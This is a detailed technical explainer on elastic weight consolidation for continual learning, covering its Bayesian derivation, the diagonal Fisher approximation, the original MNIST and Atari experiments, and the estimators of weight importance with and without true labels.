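# Elastic weight consolidation and Fisher-weighted penalties against forgetting, with and without labels

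## Forgetting, and the idea of protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on a new task without destroying what it learned from an old one. It adds a penalty for changing the weights to the ordinary training objective. Every weight can still change, but the penalty is larger for weights that mattered more to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method at DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), though most later papers date it to 2017, when the journal version came out. They used the Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, to measure how much each weight matters. EWC is still a routine baseline in continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies networks that must keep learning as their data change.

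### How training overwrites old skills

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that fix this arithmetic are its parameters, or weights. Write θ for the whole list of them and θᵢ for a single one. A classifier produces one score f for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(y = c | x) = exp(f_c) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

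The loss measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope, then recomputes the slopes and repeats.

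Suppose a network has learned task A and then trains only on data from task B. All the slopes now come from B's loss, so the weights that task A relied on move along with the rest. The result is catastrophic forgetting, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define in *Beyond Static Models* as a sharp decline in performance on previous tasks when a model trains on new ones.

The severity of the effect was a surprise. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small updates made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that the updates do not cancel out. One of McCloskey and Cohen's networks thoroughly learned 17 sums, those from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, before moving on to other material.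 People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first fairly gradually, but *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the network's forgetting as "anything but gradual".

Such networks are large enough to learn both tasks. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, the same network learns both A and B if training mixes examples of the two. Some setting of the weights therefore serves both tasks, but nothing in training on B alone keeps the weights near it.

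In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, into five tasks of two classes each and trained a network on them in turn. After the last task, the unprotected network averaged 69.5% accuracy across all five, where guessing gives 50%. With EWC at its best setting, the average was 84.9%. On handwritten digits, the corresponding figures were 85.4% and 99.1%. This is an easier version of the problem, because the network had a separate output layer for each task and was always told which task each image came from.

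Large pretrained models forget too, though how much depends heavily on how they are trained. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and instructions. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, scored 40.9% on the paper's measure of forgetting, while low-rank adaptation, which confines the change in each weight matrix to a small subspace, scored 0.6%. The obvious remedy is to retrain on all the data, old and new, and practitioners in industry tend to do this. For large language models, Chen and colleagues consider it too expensive to repeat at every update, and the old data may be private or gone.

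The less demanding remedies fall into three broad families. Replay keeps some old examples, or generates imitations of them, and mixes them into the new training. It addresses forgetting most directly, but it needs storage and repeated computation, and *SPARS* (2026) notes that strict memory or privacy limits can rule it out. A second family gives each task its own parameters, by adding modules or by switching parts of the network on and off. Complete separation prevents forgetting, but tasks can then no longer help one another, and the network must be told which task it faces. EWC belongs to the third family, parameter regularisation, which keeps one network of fixed size and penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depended on. It stores no examples, but its success depends on how well it estimates importance, and van de Ven and colleagues report that such methods often struggle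 when the network must tell apart classes that it never saw together. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on language models and found that none handled every pattern of change well.

### The penalty as a set of springs

While training on task B, EWC minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

The first term, L_B(θ), is the ordinary loss on task B. In the second, θ∗ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on task A, and the full list θ∗ is the anchor. The squared difference grows as the weight moves away from its anchor in either direction. Each parameter has its own importance weight, Fᵢ, while the penalty strength λ is a single number for the whole network. A larger λ protects task A more but restricts learning on task B. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training on B, while a very large value nearly freezes every weight whose importance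 is above zero.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the method "elastic" because the penalty acts like a spring tying each weight to its old value. A spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance d stores energy ½kd² and pulls back with force kd. The penalty has the same form, with stiffness λFᵢ, so it pulls weight i towards its old value with force λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ). The weight settles where this pull balances the slope of task B's loss. Training on B therefore mostly changes the weights that matter less to task A. For example, suppose λ = 10 and B's loss has a slope of 0.2 for each of two weights. A weight with importance 4 moves by 0.2/(10 × 4) = 0.005, while one with importance 0.04 moves by 0.5, a hundred times as far.

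A uniform penalty, which holds every weight equally firmly, works much less well. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried one, performance on A fell much less than under plain training, but the network could not learn B properly because the penalty restricted the weights important for B as firmly as those important for A. Penalizing changes to some weights more than others helps only if there is a good solution for B near the old one. They expected there to be one because large networks have far more parameters than necessary, so many different settings of θ perform equally well, and some setting that suits B probably lies close to θ∗.

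The formula replaces task A's data, however large the dataset, with two stored numbers per weight, the anchor and the importance. The quadratic form follows from Bayes' rule after some approximations.

### What the Fisher information measures

The importance weights come from the Fisher information of the network after it has learned task A:

Fᵢ = E_x E_y [ (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)² ], evaluated at θ = θ∗

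E stands for an average. The outer average is over inputs x from task A, and the inner one is over labels y drawn from the network's own probabilities p(y | x, θ∗) for each input. The quantity averaged is the squared slope of the label's log probability with respect to weight i.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, one input and two classes, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which equals 0.8 at θ∗. The slope of the log probability at θ∗ is 0.2 for the first class and −0.8 for the second, so the squared slopes are 0.04 and 0.64. F is the average of these squares weighted by the model's own class probabilities, so F = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct class.

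Why should this number measure importance? Because it says how far the predictions move when the weight moves. The usual yardstick for the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they agree and grows as they part. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the relation for a small change d in the weights:

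KL(new predictions ‖ old predictions) ≈ ½ dᵀF d

In the one-weight model, increasing θ by 0.1 raises the probability of the first class from 80% to about 81.6%. The formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0008, and the true value is 0.00077. The approximation gets worse as the change grows, because the formula leaves out terms of third order and higher.

F in this relation is a full matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, the entries that pair each weight with itself. This diagonal approximation ignores how weights act together and reduces the right-hand side to ½ Σᵢ Fᵢdᵢ². Multiplying this by λ gives the EWC penalty, which is therefore approximately λ times the average shift in the network's predictions on task A's inputs.

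The penalty therefore protects what the network predicts, right or wrong. If the network misclassified some of task A's images, EWC preserves those mistakes too. Measuring importance also requires old inputs but not their true labels. Many implementations do use true labels, as a shortcut that replaces the inner average with the one correct label from the training set. The result is usually called the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warn in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this name is misleading, because a training label is not a sample from the model's predictions and so the shortcut does not estimate the Fisher information in the ordinary statistical sense. We call the version with labels from the model's own predictions the model Fisher.

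There is recent evidence that even the shortcut picks out weights that matter. For language models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, *MixSD* (2026) computed a diagonal empirical Fisher from 979 general-domain examples and measured how much different fine-tuning updates fell on the high-scoring weights. That overlap correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 respectively, and predicted it much better than the size of the update did. The correlation is what one would expect if EWC's premise holds at this scale, but it does not establish that penalising changes to those weights would have prevented the forgetting.

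### Learning from inputs alone

So far the data for task B have been labelled, meaning that each input is paired with the correct output, such as a photograph with the word "dog". Unlabelled data contain only the inputs, and most of the data a model receives once it is in use are unlabelled.

A pseudo-label is a label the model assigns itself, in the simplest case the class it considers most probable. Pseudo-labels make it possible to run procedures that require labels, but Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, call them inevitably inaccurate when the inputs have shifted away from the training data. Taking the most probable class also differs from sampling from the model's probabilities. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 80% and 20%, sampling picks the second class one time in five, whereas the pseudo-label is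 always the first class.

Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Ordinary changes, such as weather that alters the lighting or a sensor that has begun to wear out, can produce out-of-distribution inputs. Accuracy often drops badly on these inputs.

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, with the aim of recovering the lost accuracy. It can work offline, on a whole collection of inputs before making final predictions, or online, where each batch arrives once and the model keeps the updates from earlier batches. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) sets out a strict version in which only the model and the incoming inputs are available.

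Without labels, adaptation needs some other loss, and *Tent* uses the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c. An even split between two classes has entropy 0.69 and a 90/10 split has 0.33, so minimising entropy makes the model more confident. *Tent* does this because confident predictions are, on the whole, more often correct. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images it cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%, although most of that gain came from recomputing the network's normalisation statistics on the new images, which alone brought the error to 17.3%. But confident predictions can also be wrong, and when Wang and colleagues adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

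Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that models adapted to out-of-distribution inputs became consistently less accurate on in-distribution ones. They addressed this forgetting with a Fisher penalty that uses pseudo-labels. Here the original distribution is task A, the incoming stream is task B, and an entropy loss replaces L_B.

### The order of work

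1. Train the network on task A in the ordinary way. This step normally uses true labels.
2. Measure importance. With the weights held at their final values, run inputs from task A through the network and compute Fᵢ for every parameter. This has to happen while some of those inputs are still at hand.
3. Store the anchor θ∗ and the importance weights. The penalty makes no further use of task A's data.
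4. Choose λ and train on task B, minimising L_B plus the penalty. In test-time adaptation this step runs on unlabelled inputs.
5. Check performance on both tasks, and report the two results separately. Van de Ven and colleagues give the reason: a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% and 0%, though the first has forgotten everything and the second has learned nothing new.

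## Deriving the penalty, and the 2017 experiments

Training usually produces a single list of weights, but the derivation of EWC starts from a probability for every possible list, given the data so far. Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior, p(θ). Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. After the data arrive, the distribution is the posterior, p(θ | D), and training is a search for its peak. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from the posterior in about a page. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) gives the same derivation in more detail and makes its assumptions explicit.

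### Task A's posterior becomes task B's prior

Write D_A and D_B for the two training sets. For a classifier, p(D | θ) is the probability that the network gives to all the correct labels in D, and its negative logarithm is the training loss, summed over the examples. Bayes' rule then gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The left side is highest at the best weights for both tasks together. On the right, the first term is minus the loss on task B. The last term doesn't contain θ, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues mistakenly wrote log p(D_B) there, as Huszár points out, but the error is harmless because that term doesn't contain θ either.) Task A affects the choice of weights only through the middle term, where the posterior after task A serves as the prior for task B.

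The derivation is exact so far. If we could compute the middle term exactly, we could discard task A's data and still find the weights that joint training would have found. This step assumes that the two datasets are independent given θ and that one θ describes both. If the same image should be labeled "3" in task A and "8" in task B, and the network can't tell which task it faces, then no setting of the weights fits both tasks, and even the exact posterior can only yield a compromise.

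### A Gaussian around the old optimum

For a real network, the middle term can't be computed exactly, because it assigns a probability to every point in a space with millions of dimensions. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature there. David MacKay pioneered its use for neural networks in 1992.

Let J(θ) = −log p(θ | D_A), and let d = θ − θ∗ be the distance moved from the weights that training on task A found. Near θ∗, a Taylor series gives

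J(θ) ≈ J(θ∗) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀH d

Here g is the list of slopes at θ∗, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. At a minimum the slopes are zero, so the middle term drops out and leaves the quadratic one, which is why the EWC penalty is quadratic. The higher the curvature for a weight, the smaller the range of values that would have fit task A's data about as well.

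If training on task A stopped early, g is not zero, and the penalty leaves out a term that it should contain. The approximation also becomes less accurate the further the weights move from θ∗. Smola, Vishwanathan and Eskin, in *Laplace Propagation*, note that the method is exact for normal distributions and works best when the posterior is tightly concentrated, which more data helps to achieve. Huszár adds that under some regularity conditions the approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite data, but that with finite data it tends to make the posterior too narrow.

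The posterior of a neural network has many peaks, and the Gaussian covers only one of them. This probably matters less than it seems, because training on task B starts from that peak and searches nearby for a solution.

### The Fisher in place of the curvature

The Hessian is expensive to compute, and away from an exact minimum some of its entries can be negative. A negative entry on the diagonal would be a disaster in a penalty, since it would reward the weight for moving away from its anchor, and the reward would grow without limit. EWC therefore substitutes the Fisher information:

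H ≈ N_A F + H_prior

N_A, the number of examples in task A, appears because F is an average over examples while the loss in the derivation is a sum. H_prior is the curvature that weight decay adds, and EWC omits this term.

It is not obvious that an average of squared slopes should equal a curvature. Take one weight and one label y, and write p for p(y | x, θ). Differentiating twice gives

−∂² log p / ∂θ² = (∂ log p / ∂θ)² − (1/p) ∂²p / ∂θ²

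We now average over the possible labels, weighting each by its probability p. In the last term, the weight p cancels the 1/p, which leaves the second derivative of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always one, so the term is zero and the average curvature equals the average squared slope. In the one-weight model of the previous section, the curvature is 0.16 whichever class is correct, which is equal to F.

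The cancellation requires labels drawn from the model's probabilities, but H depends on the training labels. F and H agree if the model's probabilities match the real label frequencies. Huszár states the condition as near-perfect predictions on task A. F and H can differ where the network is wrong or overconfident.

Replacing H with the model Fisher removes the penalty's direct dependence on the true labels. They then affect the penalty only through θ∗, the weights learned by training on them. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) derives the penalty this way, estimating F from sampled inputs paired with labels sampled from the model. Huszár writes the same formula with the empirical Fisher, and the 2017 paper does not say which version it used.

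F also has practical advantages. It needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training computes anyway, and because it is an average of squares, it can never be negative. *Progress & Compress* (2018) describes it as a surrogate for the Hessian that is guaranteed to be positive semi-definite, so the penalty never decreases in any direction away from the anchor.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also replaced N_A in the derivation with an adjustable penalty strength, λ. The theory therefore determines the relative penalties on the weights, while the overall strength is found by trial. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the theoretical scale and multiplied it by a separate factor. A best value far from 1 for this factor would indicate a poor approximation. On their sequence of digit tasks the best value was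 3, even with a better approximation than EWC's.

### Keeping only the diagonal

The last step is to drop every entry of F off the diagonal, which leaves the penalty (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)².

An example with two weights shows how it works. Training on task A left both weights at 1, so the anchor is (1, 1), and their importances are 10 and 0.1. Task B's loss is ½[(θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)²], which is lowest when both weights equal 3. With λ = 1, EWC minimises

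½[(θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)²] + ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]

Setting each slope to zero gives θᵢ = (3 + Fᵢ)/(1 + Fᵢ), an average of the new optimum, with weight 1, and the old optimum, with weight Fᵢ. The first weight ends at 13/11, or about 1.18, and the second at 3.1/1.1, or about 2.82. The table compares these values with the results of no penalty and of a uniform penalty of 5.05, the mean of the two importances.

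| Penalty | Final weights | Rise in task A's loss | Task B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 20.2 | 0 |
| Uniform, 5.05 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.55 | 2.79 |
| EWC | (1.18, 2.82) | 0.33 | 1.67 |

The uniform penalty is worse on both tasks, and retuning it doesn't help much. Lowering its strength to about 1.8 lets it match EWC on task B, but task A's loss then rises by 2.5. EWC does as well as training on both tasks at once because task A's loss in this example is exactly quadratic, with no interaction between weights.

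Real weights interact. Keep the same anchor, write d₁ and d₂ for the changes in the two weights, and suppose that task A's loss rises by

2.5(d₁ + d₂)² + 0.025(d₁ − d₂)²

Task A is now very sensitive to the sum of the weights and hardly sensitive to their difference. Each weight has a curvature of 5.05, so the diagonal entries are equal and EWC turns into the uniform penalty. If task B's optimum is at (3, −1), the weights can reach it without changing their sum. A penalty with the full matrix would move them to about (2.82, −0.82) and leave task B with a loss of only 0.03. The diagonal penalty stops them at about (1.33, 0.67), where task B's loss is 2.79, and so prevents learning that would have raised task A's loss very little. If task B's optimum is at (3, 3), the diagonal penalty instead underestimates the rise in task A's loss, predicting 0.55 when the true rise is 1.09.

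Ritter and colleagues measured how much this matters with a Kronecker-factored approximation, which keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers. They approximated each layer's matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the full matrix has 100 million entries and the two factors have 10,000 each.

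They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 tasks in a row, each with the pixels of handwritten digits shuffled in a different way. With the factored matrix, average accuracy over all 50 tasks stayed above 90%, almost as high as for a network trained on all of them at once. The diagonal version did worse on the first task, on the latest task and on average at every penalty strength they showed. No strength gave it a good balance between old and new tasks, so the problem was not poor tuning.

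*Laplace Redux* (2021), a survey and software library for the Laplace approximation, also says the factored matrix greatly improves on EWC's diagonal. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the idea to fine-tuning large pretrained models. The diagonal is still common, according to *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025). For image generators, that paper proposes another replacement, a matrix built from a single direction in weight space, which it says these models provide without extra computation.

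### Earlier quadratic penalties

Kirkpatrick and colleagues name several earlier methods that summarise old data with a quadratic. Laplace propagation splits a dataset into parts, fits a Gaussian to each, and keeps refitting them until they agree. It has to return to each part of the data, whereas EWC visits each task once. Smola and colleagues applied it to Gaussian processes and support vector machines, which predate deep learning. ELLA, a 2013 algorithm, learns tasks in sequence, but it inverts matrices with as many rows as there are parameters, which mostly confined it to linear and logistic regression.

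The closest forerunner is French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*. They penalised movement away from the old weights with a full Hessian, and they estimated it with neither the old labels nor the old inputs. They fed random noise into the trained network and took whatever came out as the correct answer. The error on these invented examples is zero by definition, so the part of the Hessian that involves second derivatives of the outputs vanishes. What is left is a sum of products of first derivatives:

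H_ij = Σ (∂y/∂θᵢ)(∂y/∂θⱼ)

where y is a network output and the sum runs over all outputs and all noise inputs. For a network trained on squared error this is, up to a constant factor, the model Fisher with noise in place of data. Importance without labels is therefore older than EWC.

French and Chater tested the method on very small networks. In one experiment, a network learned four patterns and then four more designed to interfere with the first set as much as possible. Afterward it classified 68% of the first set correctly with the penalty, compared with 10% under ordinary training. In another, a network with three hidden units learned the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress one at a time, then relearned the earlier ones about 45% faster with the penalty than without. The method couldn't be used on large networks because it stored the full matrix, and French and Chater suggested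 exploring a diagonal version. EWC's running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples, which made it practical for deep networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues admit that this efficiency relies on a "crude Laplace approximation".

### Shuffled digits

The main test on labelled data used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each task applied its own fixed random shuffle to the pixels of every image. The shuffled images look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so every task is equally hard for it. All tasks used the same ten digit labels. Once training moved to the next task, it used no more images from the previous one.

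The first comparison trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in sequence, with 20 passes through each dataset. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches, the network forgot task A as soon as training switched to task B, and forgot more with each later task. The comparison also included the uniform penalty, often called L2 regularisation, which kept the network from learning B. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and stayed accurate on the old ones. These results follow the same pattern as the two-weight table, but in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

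Dropout was the strongest existing remedy for forgetting on these tasks. It switches off randomly chosen units during training, here 20% of the inputs and half of the hidden units, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. Earlier studies had got reasonable results with it on at most two permutations. To give dropout a fair chance, Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched over 50 random combinations of settings, with hidden layers of up to 2,000 units. They also stopped training on a task when the error across all the permutations so far kept rising, and returned to the best weights. Average accuracy with dropout still fell as the tasks accumulated, while the error under EWC grew only modestly.

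These results support the central claim that protecting some weights more than others works where protecting all of them equally fails. The test is narrow, though, because shuffling changes the inputs completely and leaves the correct answers unchanged, which few real changes of task do. The 50-task sequence of Ritter and colleagues also shows that the diagonal penalty performs much worse than a more accurate approximation when the sequence is long and the network is small.

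Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the same kind of task to test whether EWC gives each task its own weights or lets tasks share them. They computed the Fisher matrix for each of two tasks and scaled each matrix so that its diagonal summed to one. They then calculated an overlap ranging from 0, when the tasks depend on entirely different weights, to 1, when the importances are proportional. For diagonal matrices the overlap is Σᵢ √(F̂₁ᵢ F̂₂ᵢ), where F̂₁ᵢ and F̂₂ᵢ are the scaled importances of weight i for the two tasks. For example, importances of (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) have an overlap of about 0.2.

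The 2017 experiments compared two degrees of pixel shuffling in a network with six hidden layers. When only a central 8-by-8 square was shuffled, the two tasks relied on similar weights at every depth. When a 26-by-26 square was shuffled, nearly the whole image, the overlap was small in the early layers and large near the output. This makes sense because the early layers have to decode different inputs, while the late ones produce the same ten answers. So EWC lets tasks share weights rather than simply dividing the network into compartments.

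Sharing increases a network's capacity but doesn't make it unlimited. The journal version of the paper adds an experiment that tests a network beyond its limit. A linear network with 1,000 weights learned to pair random binary patterns with binary outcomes, one pattern after another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues counted a pattern as remembered while its signal in the network's output was stronger than the noise from the others. At first the network forgot at the same rate under EWC and plain gradient descent. As the number of patterns approached 1,000, the memory of the first pattern began to fade exponentially under gradient descent and much more slowly under EWC, and the network then retained a larger share of the patterns under EWC.

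Beyond that point, EWC did worse than no protection at all. Its importance values accumulate and never decrease, so every weight becomes harder to change with each new pattern. The paper warns of a "blackout catastrophe", in which a full network can neither recall old memories nor store new ones. It reports no such failure in its other experiments and suggests that those networks were well under capacity.

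### Ten Atari games

The hardest test used reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers. The program was a deep Q-network, which takes the screen of an Atari game as input and estimates the future reward of each joystick action. Kirkpatrick and colleagues started from 19 games that such a network can learn to play at human level when trained on one alone. They drew ten sets of ten games and trained on each set with four random seeds. The network played the games in random order, each for a long stretch, and returned to the same game several times. At regular intervals they tested it on all ten games without letting it learn from the test.

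On each game, a score of 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level. Scores above 1 counted as 1, so the highest possible total across the ten games was 10. Under plain training the total never reached 1, because the agent could play at most one game at a time and forgot it when training on the next began. With EWC it learned to play several. The two totals diverged once the agent started returning to games that the penalty had protected.

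But EWC was one part of a larger system. The agent also had

- a separate replay buffer for each game it recognised, which stored recent experience from that game and fed it back in mixed order during training;
- a task-recognition module, which kept a simple statistical model of each game's screen, chose the one that best explained the current images, and created a new one when none fitted;
- a bias and a gain for every unit that were specific to each game, so that a unit's output could be shifted and rescaled without any change to the shared weights.

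The network also had about four times as many parameters as the standard one. The penalty for a game took effect only after 20 million frames of play. λ was set to 400 after a search. Each time the game changed, the agent computed the Fisher information from 100 small batches in the replay buffer.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested one of these aids by telling the agent which game it was playing. The score improved only slightly, so task recognition was not a major limit on performance. They did not report how much of the success depended on the replay buffers or the game-specific parameters. The experiment therefore shows that EWC can work inside an agent that learns from rewards, but not how well it would work on its own. Neither agent matched the scores of ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

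### Adding noise to the weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the Fisher partly caused the remaining gap, and tested it without a second task. They trained an agent on a single game, such as Breakout, added random noise to its weights, and recorded how far its score fell as the noise grew. Each measurement covered ten full games, with fresh noise at every time step.

The test compared three kinds of noise. Uniform noise disturbed every weight equally. Inverse-Fisher noise had a variance of roughly 1/Fᵢ for weight i, so it caused the largest disturbances in the weights that EWC would allow to change most. If two weights had importances of 10 and 0.1, the typical disturbance to the second would be about ten times as large as to the first. Null-space noise disturbed the weights only in the null space of the Fisher, the directions in which the Fisher is zero and the network's output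 should not change.

Whichever game the agent had learned, it tolerated inverse-Fisher noise better than uniform noise. This is direct evidence that the diagonal Fisher ranks the weights usefully, and it doesn't depend on how well λ was tuned or which task comes next. Null-space noise lowered the score as much as inverse-Fisher noise did, although it should have had no effect. Kirkpatrick et al. concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights don't matter, and considered this its chief limitation.

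The derivation suggests at least two explanations. The Fisher describes only very small movements around θ∗, and a weight with no effect there can have a large effect further away. For example, a rectified unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its total input is negative for every example in the sample, the slopes for its incoming weights are all zero and so is their importance, but a big enough change to those weights will switch the unit on. The diagonal may also be responsible, since it omits interactions between weights when thousands move at once. The noise test cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, EWC does not penalize changes to a weight with zero importance, so training on task B can move it any distance.

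## Estimating importance from the old data

Implementations of EWC compute the importance weights in at least five ways. Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no official code, and van de Ven found that later papers rarely describe the calculation. The choice of method affects how long the calculation takes, which λ works, and whether it needs true labels.

### Where labels enter

As explained earlier, the Fisher information depends on task A's inputs but not on their true labels. A formula in Kunstner and colleagues makes this explicit for softmax classifiers. Write p_c for the network's probability of class c on input x, and J_c for the slope of that class's score with respect to weight i. The contribution of x to Fᵢ is then

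Σ_c p_c J_c² − (Σ_c p_c J_c)²

This is the variance of the score slopes, with each class weighted by its probability, and it doesn't depend on which class is correct. A weight is important when changing it would raise the scores of some plausible classes more than others. If the change raises every score equally, the probabilities stay the same and the contribution is zero.

Training the classifier still requires true labels, but anyone with the trained classifier and unlabelled images from task A can compute F.

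### Five estimators

Let N be the number of inputs from task A, C the number of classes, and s_c the slope of log p_c with respect to weight i at θ∗. Let ŷ be a label drawn at random from the network's probabilities and t the true label. The table lists the five versions that van de Ven collected from papers and code.

| Estimator | Formula for Fᵢ | Backward passes | True labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
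| Exact | (1/N) Σₓ Σ_c p_c s_c² | N × C | No |
| Exact on a subset | The same, over n random inputs | n × C | No |
| Sampled label | (1/N) Σₓ s_ŷ² | N | No |
| Empirical Fisher | (1/N) Σₓ s_t² | N | Yes |
| Batched empirical Fisher | (1/K) Σ over K batches of (Σₓ s_t)² | K | Yes |

Most of the computation goes into backward passes, each of which computes the slopes of one quantity with respect to all the weights at once. The exact version needs one pass per class for each input, so 10,000 inputs and 100 classes take a million passes. Using only 500 random inputs cuts this to 50,000. The value for each of those inputs is still exact, so the only error comes from which inputs were sampled.

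Sampling one label per input takes 10,000 passes. The result is noisy but unbiased, so it would average out to the exact value over many repetitions. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing several labels per input wastes time, because each draw repeats most of the same calculation.

The empirical Fisher takes 10,000 passes, as many as sampling. The batched version adds up the gradients of a mini-batch and squares the total. With 128 examples to a batch, it needs only 79 passes, and a graphics processor handles the examples within each batch in parallel.

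The versions that use true labels are the most common. *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning* (2025) describes the true label as a common choice for EWC and the sampled label as an alternative. Van de Ven thinks the batched version is probably the most widely used, because two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, compute importance that way.

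### A worked example at 90% confidence

Take the one-weight, two-class model from earlier, and suppose that training has left the probability p of the first class at 0.9 instead of 0.8. The slope of the log probability is now 0.1 for the first class and −0.9 for the second, and the squares are 0.01 and 0.81. The exact importance is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

which equals p(1 − p).

A sampled label gives 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 one time in ten, which averages to the true value of 0.09. An estimate averaged over 500 inputs like this one is typically off by about 12% of the true value, and one averaged over 10,000 by less than 3%.

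The empirical Fisher is 0.01 if the likelier class is the true one and 0.81 if it isn't. Over many inputs with p = 0.9, these values average to the exact value, 0.09, only if the likelier class is correct for 90% of them. A model whose probabilities match the real frequencies is calibrated. If the model is overconfident and the likelier class is correct only 80% of the time, the average is 0.17, almost twice the exact value. If the model has fitted every training label, the average is 0.01, a ninth of the exact value.

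The error depends on the example, so changing λ can't cancel it, as it could if every weight's importance were off by the same proportion. At this level of confidence, the empirical Fisher counts one example that the network gets wrong as much as 81 that it gets right, whereas the exact formula counts them all equally. The empirical Fisher therefore gives extra protection to the weights behind the network's mistakes, including apparent mistakes that come from bad labels. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) reports that in small two-class networks trained with 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance in the empirical Fisher.

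### The dispute over true labels

The best-known defence of the empirical Fisher in continual learning comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. They argue that the true Fisher takes too much computation because it needs several backward passes per input. They add that using the empirical Fisher instead should do little harm, because the two behave very similarly at a good optimum, where the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct label.

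The objection that the true Fisher takes too much compute applies only to calculating it exactly. Using one sampled label per input takes the same compute as using one true label, and Kunstner and colleagues note that optimisation researchers were already doing this in 2015. They suspect that people avoid the true Fisher mainly because deep learning libraries lack convenient implementations.

Kunstner and colleagues also argue that being close to a minimum is not enough to make the two versions agree. Some setting of the weights must also reproduce the real label probabilities, and there must be enough data for training to find it. They illustrated this with logistic regression on 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds. At the minimum, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation when the clouds had the same shape, as logistic regression implicitly assumes, but badly wrong when the shapes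 differed. Yet the classifiers were at least 85% accurate in the mismatched cases, against 73% in the matched case, so high accuracy doesn't show that the empirical Fisher is a good approximation.

A deep network can represent almost any label probabilities, so it can also fit its training labels almost perfectly, and the slopes for the true labels then shrink towards zero. In the worked example, if the likelier class is correct and p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the exact value falls to 0.0099 and the empirical value to 0.0001. Both become small, as Chaudhry and colleagues expected, but the exact value grows from 9 times the empirical value to 99 times.

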